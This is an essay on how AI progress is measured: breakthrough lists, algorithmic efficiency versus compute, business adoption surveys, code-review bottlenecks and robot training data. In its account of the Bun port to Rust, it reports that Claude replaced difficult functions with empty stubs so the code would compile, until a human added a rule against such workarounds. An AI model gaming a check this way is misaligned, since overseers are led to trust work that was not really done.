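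Lee counts only one breakthrough, the moment in 2012 when neural networks and backpropagation began to beat everything else. Constantin does not list that moment. Her only two major advances are those basic ideas themselves, which researchers had long before 2012. Alexander leaves out backpropagation. Brooks does not separate the steps. He thinks that once a method works in the laboratory, "tweaks" to the same idea arrive every six months or so and can feel like revolutions.

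AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players, is not listed as a breakthrough on any of the lists. Lee classes it as an application, and Alexander includes only steps towards LLMs. But AlphaGo relied on reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error that developers later used to train reasoning models. Someone writing a history of that method would probably rank AlphaGo much higher.

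Some of these differences are factual. Lee said that beating people at chess was an application of deep learning, but Deep Blue won its match in 1997, fifteen years before the breakthrough he describes, with a search algorithm from the 1980s. Unless he meant DeepMind's later chess program, he was wrong. Researchers can also check Schmidhuber's claim that he published a form of the transformer in 1991 by comparing the equations, and he says that the standard transformer adds steps to the 1991 design. They can agree on exactly what the two designs share and still disagree about whether to call the older one a transformer.

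Whether the transformer appears on a list of breakthroughs depends mainly on how finely the list's author counts them. Lee counts only changes in the basic method, while Alexander also counts new designs that lead to new abilities. They could agree on when the transformer appeared, how it works and what people have built with it. More facts about 2017 would not settle which of them is right, because each uses the word "breakthrough" consistently. Reasoning models raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

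Lists of breakthroughs also depend on when people write them. Constantin included neural Turing machines, which are networks that learn to read and write to a separate memory. They have had far less influence than the transformer, which appeared a few months after her essay. Schmidhuber points out that a history of AI written in the 1980s would have emphasised logic and expert rules, and one written in the early 2000s would have emphasised statistical methods that deep learning has since overshadowed. His own history begins in 1676 with the chain rule of calculus, which backpropagation uses.

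Estimates of how long AI will have to wait for its next breakthrough depend on which list of past advances is used. A list with one breakthrough in seventy years makes another seem remote, while a list of six landmarks from the same period, three of them since 2017, makes another seem likely within a few years. A forecaster who says that AI needs "another breakthrough" should therefore name a past advance of the size she has in mind and estimate the wait from the gaps between advances of that size.

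AlexNet's success in 2012 also weakens the assumption that the next breakthrough must start with a new idea. Most of the methods behind it had been published more than twenty years earlier, but people didn't yet have the data and computers to show what those methods could do.

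## How much measured progress came from new ideas

Since AlexNet, researchers have improved their methods while also spending far more on compute, so we can't tell from progress alone how much came from ideas. Several teams have tried to separate the two. They generally find that compute contributed more to the best models, but their estimates of how fast methods improve range from about 1.6 times to 60 times a year.

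### Effective compute

Researchers usually make the comparison in effective compute, which is physical compute (the number of calculations the computers do) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how many times more calculations the older methods would have needed for the same result.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 100 units of compute. Three years later it trains another with 1,000 units, using methods that need a quarter as much compute for the same result. Physical compute has grown tenfold and efficiency fourfold, so effective compute has grown 40-fold. To divide the credit, researchers take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 10 is 1 and the logarithm of 4 is about 0.6, for a total of 1.6. Physical compute therefore accounts for 1/1.6, or 62 percent, of the growth, and better methods account for 38 percent.

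We can't tell from the size of an efficiency gain how many ideas went into it. One new design could make training four times as efficient, and so could two dozen adjustments worth 6 percent each, or a cleaner set of training texts.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models published over these years. For each one they had the number of parameters *N*, the number of training tokens *D*, the publication date and the loss on standard collections of text. They took the scaling law and let parameters and data become more valuable with time:

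*L* = (*A*/*N*ᵅ) × e^(−*at*) + (*B*/*D*ᵝ) × e^(−*bt*)

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which methods improve. If *a* is 0.1, the part of the loss caused by limited model size is about 10 percent smaller for a model of the same size published a year later. If *a* and *b* are both zero, only larger models and more data can reduce the loss.

The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7 times a year. If that trend is extended from 2014 to 2023, better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of roughly 22,000, while physical compute grew about a million times. Measured on a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58 percent of the combined gain. Ho and colleagues also averaged each factor's contribution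 over the different orders in which the factors could be added, and by that measure algorithms accounted for only 5 to 40 percent of the improvement in performance.

The transformer cut the compute needed for the same performance by an estimated factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This was about 20 percent of the total gain from methods, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. The other 80 percent or so would have come from other improvements.

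These figures are uncertain. The data contain no direct measurement of the 22,000-fold gain, and methods improved as budgets grew, so their effects are hard to separate. The model also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the study, reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

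### Why later estimates are higher

Loss on old texts is a poor guide to what people want from a model, but benchmarks have their own problem, since models soon reach the top score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

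where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is now the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply scores rise with capability, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. They put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and an *α* of 1, the formula predicts 50 percent for GPT-4 and 74 percent for GPT-5. The same method lies behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

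With all the models on one scale, a researcher can choose a level of capability and see how much less training compute later models needed to reach it. According to Epoch AI, the study's main estimate was that the compute needed fell by a factor of 6 each year, and two other ways of analysing the data gave factors of about 10 and 20.

In the same month, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated how quickly the training compute needed to match an already achieved ability falls, which is called catch-up progress. It drew lines through the models that used training compute most efficiently at each date between 2023 and 2025, and these implied that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

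| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 2× to 50×, across families of models |
| MIRI, 2025 | Benchmark scores, including later training | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× |

The differences compound quickly. Over three years, 2.7 times a year comes to about 20 times, and 60 times a year comes to 216,000.

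Some of the difference probably reflects real progress. The 2024 study covers only pre-training and ends in 2023. The later studies include some of the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

Another part of the measured progress comes from compute that researchers leave out of their counts. Distillation, for example, trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which must be trained first. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and took only 3 percent as much compute to train. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so DistilBERT's developers appear to have become more than thirty times as efficient.

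Small samples can also produce absurd rates of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If methods improved fivefold every month, they would improve 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. The two companies had probably been using different methods all along. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that techniques particular to one developer can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61.

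The same research helps explain how catch-up can be so fast even though compute still drives the best models. At the frontier, compute grew nearly 5,000 times, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5. Compute accounts for 81 percent of the combined contribution of these two factors. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where it made existing abilities cheaper. Fast catch-up is therefore weak evidence that new ideas are extending what the best models can do.

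Ho's own best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

Similar rates of progress may have different causes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates of about 3- to 4-fold progress a year. It argues that two concern the cost of training and the third concerns the cost of running a model, which fell mostly because of distillation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead treats similar rates for training and running models as a reason to pool them. Pooling makes sense for predicting costs but doesn't help much in counting new ideas, because a company can lower running costs by distilling each new model with a technique it already has.

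### Removing ideas one at a time

In the statistical studies, any progress that compute can't explain counts as the effect of better methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the methods directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They ran ablations on a small modern transformer, replacing one part at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss.

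Most of the improvements were modest. A newer way of representing word order saved a factor of 1.44, a better rule for correcting the weights saved a factor of 1.67, and a better way of keeping the network's internal numbers in a manageable range saved a factor of 1.87. A newer activation function, the small calculation each unit applies to its total, saved only a factor of 1.17.

Measuring the gains separately also exaggerates their combined effect. Multiplying them all, including the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, gives a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but the complete modern network was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. This may be because an old part works badly in a network designed around newer ones, which makes its replacement look better than it is.

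Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for improvements they had not tested, such as cleaner data and better ways of dividing text into tokens. The total gain was still only about 76-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study.

### Why the transformer is worth more in a large model

The researchers found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The loss above the scaling law's floor fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the transformer.

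With these exponents, ten times the compute removes 14 percent of the LSTM's avoidable loss and 19 percent of the transformer's. The difference is easy to overlook after one tenfold increase, but after six, the LSTM still has 40 percent of its original avoidable loss and the transformer has 28 percent. Further reductions take so much compute at that point that the LSTM would need far more to catch up.

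| Comparison with an LSTM | Compute saved by the transformer |
|---|---|
| Small models, at a loss of 5.3 | 7.9× |
| Better models, at a loss of 4.4 | 29× |
| Typical 2017 budget | about 77× |
| Typical 2023 budget | 352× |

The figures for 2017 and 2023 come from extending the fitted curves beyond the models the team trained. The last figure is for an early kind of transformer without later refinements.

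Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data also matters more in large models. It contributes a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, and the remaining improvements contribute about 2.6. Multiplied by the transformer's factor, these give a total gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of that gain, and the transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing together account for 88 percent.

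This is very different from the 20 percent that the 2024 study attributed to the transformer. That study assumed that the transformer lowers the avoidable loss by the same proportion, about 4.6 percent, in models of every size. On that assumption, the compute saving rises only from 6.6 to 7.2 times when the budget grows a thousandfold. On the newer figures, progress in methods came mostly from two changes, which seems to support much more strongly the view that AI advances through occasional large ideas.

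But the total is very uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. They also extrapolated the LSTM curve to roughly 100,000 times the compute of their largest LSTM runs, and a better-tuned LSTM might have scaled differently. It is more certain that a few changes account for most of the gain, because the two changes did so in all these tests.

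The performance of 2023 required both the transformer and larger budgets, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. A laboratory that adopted the transformer in 2017 but kept a very small budget would have gained a factor of about 8, while one that raised its budget to the 2023 level but kept the LSTM would have used about 352 times as much compute as it needed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which training compute caps the gains from better methods. Let *A* be the quality of the methods and *T* the training compute. Capability equals *A* × *T* until *A* reaches *T*, and then stays at *T*² even if *A* keeps rising. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further to 1,000 has no effect until the laboratory buys more compute.

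Researchers can measure rapid progress in methods even when nobody has had a new idea. Suppose a company keeps the same modern design and trains it with more compute every year. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. A yearly rate therefore means little unless readers know which older method the researchers used for comparison.

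An idea that helps only at large scale is also hard to recognise. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. This suggests a field short of compute would find fewer such ideas. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers may have found ideas that suit large compute budgets because their own budgets kept growing. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have looked for ideas that work in small models, as university labs already do to some extent.

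### How much of the gain is better data

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network that LeCun and others had used in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It had fewer than 10,000 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images. The original images had apparently been lost, so he made similar ones from a later collection. He then asked how much the methods developed in the 33 years since 1989 would have helped.

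| Version | Error on new digits | Mistakes among 2,007 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 4.09% | 82 |
| 1989 methods, about seven times the data | 2.74% | 54 |
| Modern methods, original data | 1.59% | 32 |
| Modern methods, about seven times the data | 1.25% | 24 |

Modern methods removed about 60 percent of the mistakes, and extra data alone removed about a third. This comparison seems to favour new ideas, although the largest single improvement came when Karpathy shifted the images by up to a pixel during training, which imitates having more data. Both changes also required more computation. The modern version processed about 3.5 times as many training examples as the original, and the version with more data processed about 30 times as many.

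Karpathy tried some later inventions without much success and observed that many others matter only in much larger networks. He thought further large gains would need a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer. A researcher in 1989 who knew everything published since would soon have been limited by the hardware.

Patel and Han (2026) made a similar comparison for language models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest compute budget, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

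Multiplying the two figures gives about 44, but the newest data and recipe together improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The yearly rate is the lowest of the estimates here, partly because small models miss gains that appear only at scale. Better data may also matter less in the largest models, because they have more room for useless text than small models do and may learn more from a bigger, messier collection.

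Beren Millidge had argued for the same conclusion before this experiment, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He thought new algorithms were starting to contribute more, most clearly in reinforcement learning. But he credited much of that to better data too, because it had made models good enough to earn their first rewards.

Ho finds it plausible that better data explains much of the gain, though he isn't sure it explains all of it. Better data would account for models improving in a year when training compute grew little, which scale-dependent methods explain less well. If he and Millidge are right, much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is careful work on training texts. That would fit better with the view that AI advances through many small improvements than with the view that it depends on rare breakthroughs, although someone still has to invent a good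 way to filter the texts.

### What efficiency cannot measure

These studies estimate how much more compute an old method would have needed to match a new one, which assumes that the old method could have matched it with enough compute. If the old method stops improving before it reaches that level, no amount of compute would be enough, and the efficiency gain is undefined.

The figure of 352 for the transformer depends on this assumption. Nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a leading 2023 model. If its loss would have kept falling along the curve, the transformer made the same performance possible with much less compute, but if the curve would have flattened, the transformer made possible something that LSTMs could never have done. The transformer counts as a breakthrough by the strict new-tasks standard only in the second case, and small experiments can't show which case is true.

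Patel and Han think that better model designs mattered mainly because they made large amounts of compute usable. In a very large training run, the corrections to the weights can grow out of control, or the computers can run out of memory. A technique that prevents these failures may save no compute in a small model that would have trained well without it.

Other methods change what a model is good for without making pre-training more efficient. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, can turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats efficiency and "qualitatively new capabilities" as separate results of algorithmic advances.

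The omission is most serious for recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered only innovations up to 2023 and left out reasoning. Patel and Han studied only pre-training, though they say many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, companies have released too little information about how much compute they use after pre-training for outsiders to work out a reliable trend.

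## Whether missing science or slow adoption limits use today

Models have improved greatly since 2012, but most companies use them for only a small part of their work. This may be because organisations are slow to adopt tools that already work, or because the tools can't yet do most of what organisations need. Capability overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for. If the overhang is large, companies could get much more out of AI without new science.

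### How long adoption usually takes

Rodney Brooks thinks forecasters make bad predictions about technology because they confuse four processes that run at very different speeds.

| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 to 20 years from an idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, sometimes far longer | Neural networks, about 60 years |
| Hype | No fixed length, but it can appear within months | Advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses, absent in mid-2025 and soon on almost every bus with an AI advertisement |
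| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | The operating system Unix, begun in 1969 and on sale 15 years later |
| Change in the economy | More than 50 years of continuous use at scale | Electricity in the home, air travel, shipping containers |

Software takes decades to spread, according to Brooks, even though it ought to spread fastest because an extra copy costs almost nothing. He says some customers wait to see how a new program works out for others, and some don't want to change how they do business. If his rule holds for ChatGPT, released in 2022, LLMs will not reach mass adoption before 2042.

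His explanation is more convincing than some of his examples. He notes that Microsoft did not adopt Linux, a free version of Unix released in 1991, until 2012. But Microsoft sold Linux's main rival, so it had good reason to be among the last to adopt it. When a reader asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that there was no reason to think this time was different.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain the delay more fully in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long chain of causes between a more capable model and its effects on society, and says the benefits and risks arise only when AI is deployed. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that each stage from invention to widespread use has its own speed limit. Some uses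 require a company to reorganise, as factories had to for electric motors, and others require new laws, institutions or norms.

The slides also include figures for estimating how much productivity could rise if people used existing AI more. About 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. That much use would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which works out to a gain of about 25 percent during the hours when people use AI. If they used it for 30 percent of their work hours with the same benefit, productivity would rise by 7.5 percent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people tend to start with the tasks where AI helps most.

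Narayanan thinks slow adoption also slows improvement in the technology itself. In his view, models have finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, which can happen only where people use them.

According to a comment in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, he told the magazine Asterisk that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That is a sensible test, because an assistant that needs months of setting up would not contradict his argument.

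### What companies report

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and the share saying yes rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about "any business function" instead. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Much of the jump probably comes from the new wording, since a firm that uses AI only to answer customers' emails might have said no to the old question and yes to the new one.

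Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 percent of firms use it, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Firms expected the unweighted share to reach 22 percent within six months. Such plans have been fairly accurate before. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9 percent of firms at the start of 2025 planned to be using AI within six months, and about that many were by the end of June.

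Other surveys give much higher numbers. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site @IT, reports that 69 percent of firms used AI in a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes differences between surveys mostly to how the question is asked.

In the same survey, 89 percent of executives reported that AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent never used it. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, although 60 percent expected no effect.

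In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners, 86 percent used AI, but only 18 percent of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These graduates are probably keener on new tools than other owners, yet 73 percent of the users paid nothing for AI or less than $100 a month (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026).

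In the Goldman survey, 93 percent of users said AI had helped their business. Such answers need checking because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. Quartz (2026) describes a METR trial in which software developers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had actually made them take 19 percent longer. METR later found signs of a speed-up with newer tools but considered that evidence unreliable.

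Most of these surveys suggest that businesses lose the gain somewhere between trying an AI tool and changing how they operate. The surveys can't show whether owners failed to reorganise around AI or found that it wasn't good enough to justify reorganising.

### Code written and software released

Programmers leave a record of each stage of their work, so it is easier to see where a gain is lost. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

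| Stage | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Daniotti (2025), in *Global diffusion and impact of generative AI*, found a similar gap between use and output with earlier tools. AI wrote an estimated 29 percent of Python functions in the United States but raised code contributions by only 3.6 percent.

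Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the code and prepare the release. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. At zero, neither can replace the other at all. Their estimate for AI's output and human effort is 0.25. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

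*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the amount of code and *H* is the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it. If both are 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and multiplying it by ten raises output to about 1.26. Output can't go above that unless people do more or AI takes over some of their work.

The gain shrinks further when the software reaches the public. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Some code may reach users long after a programmer writes it, as Quartz points out, and the data leave out software that companies build for their own use.

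*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm with unusually few obstacles to adoption. The firm gave its programmers AI tools with no spending limits, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study's records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

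To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two other methods gave average gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither was clearly different from zero, although the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Even at this firm, developers produced only about 12 percent more when they started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up over months.

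The extra code doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but that measure misses many defects. The company seems to have eased the bottleneck in human review by reorganising the process around software it could already buy.

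AI adoption raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the 12 percent gain was too small to distinguish from chance. He and colleagues regard this company's gains as an upper bound, so firms that depend mostly on old software will probably benefit less.

### Reliability and learning on the job

Human reviewers are needed partly because models make mistakes, so the review bottleneck may be a sign that models lack some abilities. METR's best-known figures give the length of task that a model completes half the time, and few employers would accept a worker who failed that often.

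If an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, and completes half of all tasks that take a person 320 minutes, it will complete 80 percent of those that take 103 minutes and 99 percent of those that take less than 5. METR has measured an even wider gap. When it first tested Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it estimated that the model could complete half of tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, but 80 percent only of those that take 27 minutes. A 50 percent success rate may be good enough for a programmer who can test each result and try again, but it is useless to a clerk who can't tell which payments are wrong.

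Dwarkesh Patel thinks people use slow adoption as an excuse for what models can't do. In *What are we scaling?*, he argued that if models were really like human workers on a server, companies would take them on faster than they hire people. A model could read all of a company's files in minutes, and every copy could share what one had learned. Companies constantly hire people despite the risk of choosing badly. He thinks they don't replace those people with models because models don't learn on the job as employees do.

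Patel illustrated this in an earlier essay with a saxophone lesson. A pupil tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next pupil must play well just from reading that account. No pupil would learn the saxophone this way, but Patel thinks people have to teach an LLM like this.

This is a good argument about whole jobs, where much of an employee's value comes from knowing the customers and remembering last year's mistakes. It is a weaker reason to dismiss slow adoption. A hospital can hire a doctor quickly because medical schools, licences, insurance and courts already exist to train doctors and deal with their errors. Most of the equivalents for AI don't exist yet, so a model as good as a doctor might still not be allowed to practise for years.

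Supporters of current methods reply that a model can improve at a job without changing its weights after every correction. A user can keep notes that go into each new prompt. A retrieval program can search past emails and contracts for information the model needs, and the developer can retrain the model every few months on the work it has done. The ARC-AGI-3 tests of 2026 support part of this reply, since GPT-6 Astra did far better with a good memory system than with only its own notes. But those tests provide little evidence about skills that take months to acquire, because a game is far shorter than a year of work in an accounts department.

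He and colleagues found that the benefit of AI kept growing with use, from 1.51 times a developer's earlier output after three months to 1.99 times after nine. Developers may have been learning what to delegate and how to ask for it. But the models also improved over those months, and busy programmers may use AI more, so the evidence is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, companies can make up for some of what models fail to learn, though doing so takes employees' time.

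### A year's work in eleven days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had persistent crashes and memory leaks because Zig leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, while Rust prevents many such errors automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate its 535,496 lines, so nobody would have done it. With up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, the translation took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices.

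Sumner created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic, which also makes Claude, so he had a strong incentive to present the project favorably. Some outside evidence supports him. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found signs that it contained the new version of Bun.

The project needed a lot of human supervision. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Bun's Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote the rules into a guide for the other copies of Claude. He reviewed the guide and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he monitored the work, read the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

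Within about two minutes of starting, copies of Claude were interfering with one another's work, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when told to make the code compile, Claude replaced some of the difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner added a rule telling the AI reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. The written instructions partly substituted for learning from experience, but Sumner had to notice the mistakes and decide what to learn from them.

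The most important check was an existing set of tests, which made more than a million individual checks on some systems. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change, looking only for faults. Sumner merged the new code after it had passed every test on all six types of computer that Bun supports and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. Nineteen known errors still got through, and his team has since fixed them.

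Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks a similar project would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily on an uncertain result. Few companies have all of these. Translating a program into another language also has an unusually clear goal, because the old program already shows what the new one should do.

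The port is strong evidence that AI can already do more of the work that a computer can check than people use it for. A company with a well-tested program and an engineer like Sumner could now attempt a job that it would have ruled out a year earlier. The port is much weaker evidence about work such as negotiating a contract, for which no comparable set of tests exists.

### Which obstacles need new science

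When a company abandons an AI project, fixing the cause may require new science, better engineering, or a change in organisation or law. The table matches each common cause with the type of fix that seems to suit it best and gives the main reason to choose a different one.

| Cause of failure | Most likely remedy | Reason to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but serious errors in high-stakes work | New science | Extra checks may make errors rare enough |
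| No lasting learning on the job | New science | Notes, retrieval and retraining may be enough |
| Poor results with old software | Engineering | A person could learn the system by working on it |
| No test of whether the result is right | Engineering | For an essay or a strategy, nobody may be able to write one |
| Too few people to review the output | Organisation | A more reliable model would need less review |
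| Staff without training or rules for using AI | Organisation | A better assistant would need less explaining |
| Unclear liability, or rules that forbid a use | Law | Lawmakers may reasonably wait for more reliable systems |

The remedies for untrained staff are fairly uncontroversial. In the Goldman survey, 77 percent of owners said more training and resources would help, and 74 percent of those using AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it. Legal obstacles can also be easy to identify. Gergely mentions that American export controls made the model Sumner used temporarily unavailable, for reasons unrelated to whether it worked.

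Errors and review are much harder to classify. Suppose an insurer's AI system decides 2 percent of claims wrongly, so clerks check every decision. A researcher might find a way to make the model almost never wrong. An engineer might add a second model that catches most of the errors, or a manager might accept mistakes on small claims and have clerks check only the large ones. Any of these could make the system worth using. The insurer arguably needs new science only if the other remedies fail or cost too much, which could be true for a hospital even if it isn't for an insurer.

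Slow adoption could mean that organisations are cautious or that the models aren't good enough, so it doesn't show whether AI needs new science or wider use of existing methods. For example, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, the share of working-age Americans using generative AI every day at work was 12.1 percent in August 2024 and 12.6 percent a year later, even though reasoning models arrived in between. Either people were slow to use a much better tool, or the tool had improved at things they don't do every day.

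A more informative test would improve the model while keeping everything else at a company the same. He and colleagues tried to approximate this by looking for a jump in output after each of three major model releases. As a check, they tested a made-up release in August 2025, when none of the three models came out, and found just as large an effect. Output was already rising so steeply as people used AI more that the researchers couldn't separate the contribution of better models.

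## Whether robots need more data or a new method

Language models learned from text that people had already written. Nobody had kept a comparable record of how people use their hands, so companies have had to make most of the training data for robots themselves. Some roboticists expect that enough of this data will do for robots what text did for chatbots. Others think that companies are collecting the wrong data, or that robots need better hands or a different way of learning.

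### How a robot learns a task

Many new robot models are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and output movements. GEN-1.5, from the start-up Generalist AI, also receives the positions of the robot's joints. It keeps the last 30 seconds in memory and produces 100 movement steps a second, according to tbreak.

Developers usually begin with human demonstrations. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of the procedure. A person controls the robot, often by moving a second arm that the robot's arm copies, and repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. The recording pairs the camera images at each moment with the movement the person chose.

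The training program then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference ‖*a* − *â*‖², where *a* is the person's movement and *â* is the network's. If the person moved the gripper 3 centimetres to the right and 1 down, and the network's output was 1 to the right and 2 down, the squared difference is 2² + 1², or 5.

People who demonstrate a task through a robot are slow and clumsy because they can barely feel what it is touching, and a robot that only copies them will be slow and clumsy too. Developers therefore let the robot practise and use reinforcement learning to make successful actions more likely. Generalist says practice is one reason its robots can work faster than the demonstrations.

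### What the companies report

The start-up Physical Intelligence wants to build models that let any robot do any task, one of its founders says in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. The company took a year to collect about 10,000 hours of robot data for its first model, π0, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* in the newsletter itcanthink. In November 2025, Generalist claimed in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had 270,000 hours and was adding more than 10,000 every week.

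Generalist also claimed a scaling law. For a given task, it predicts the error in the network's movements as

*L*(*D*) = (*D*₀/*D*)ᵅ

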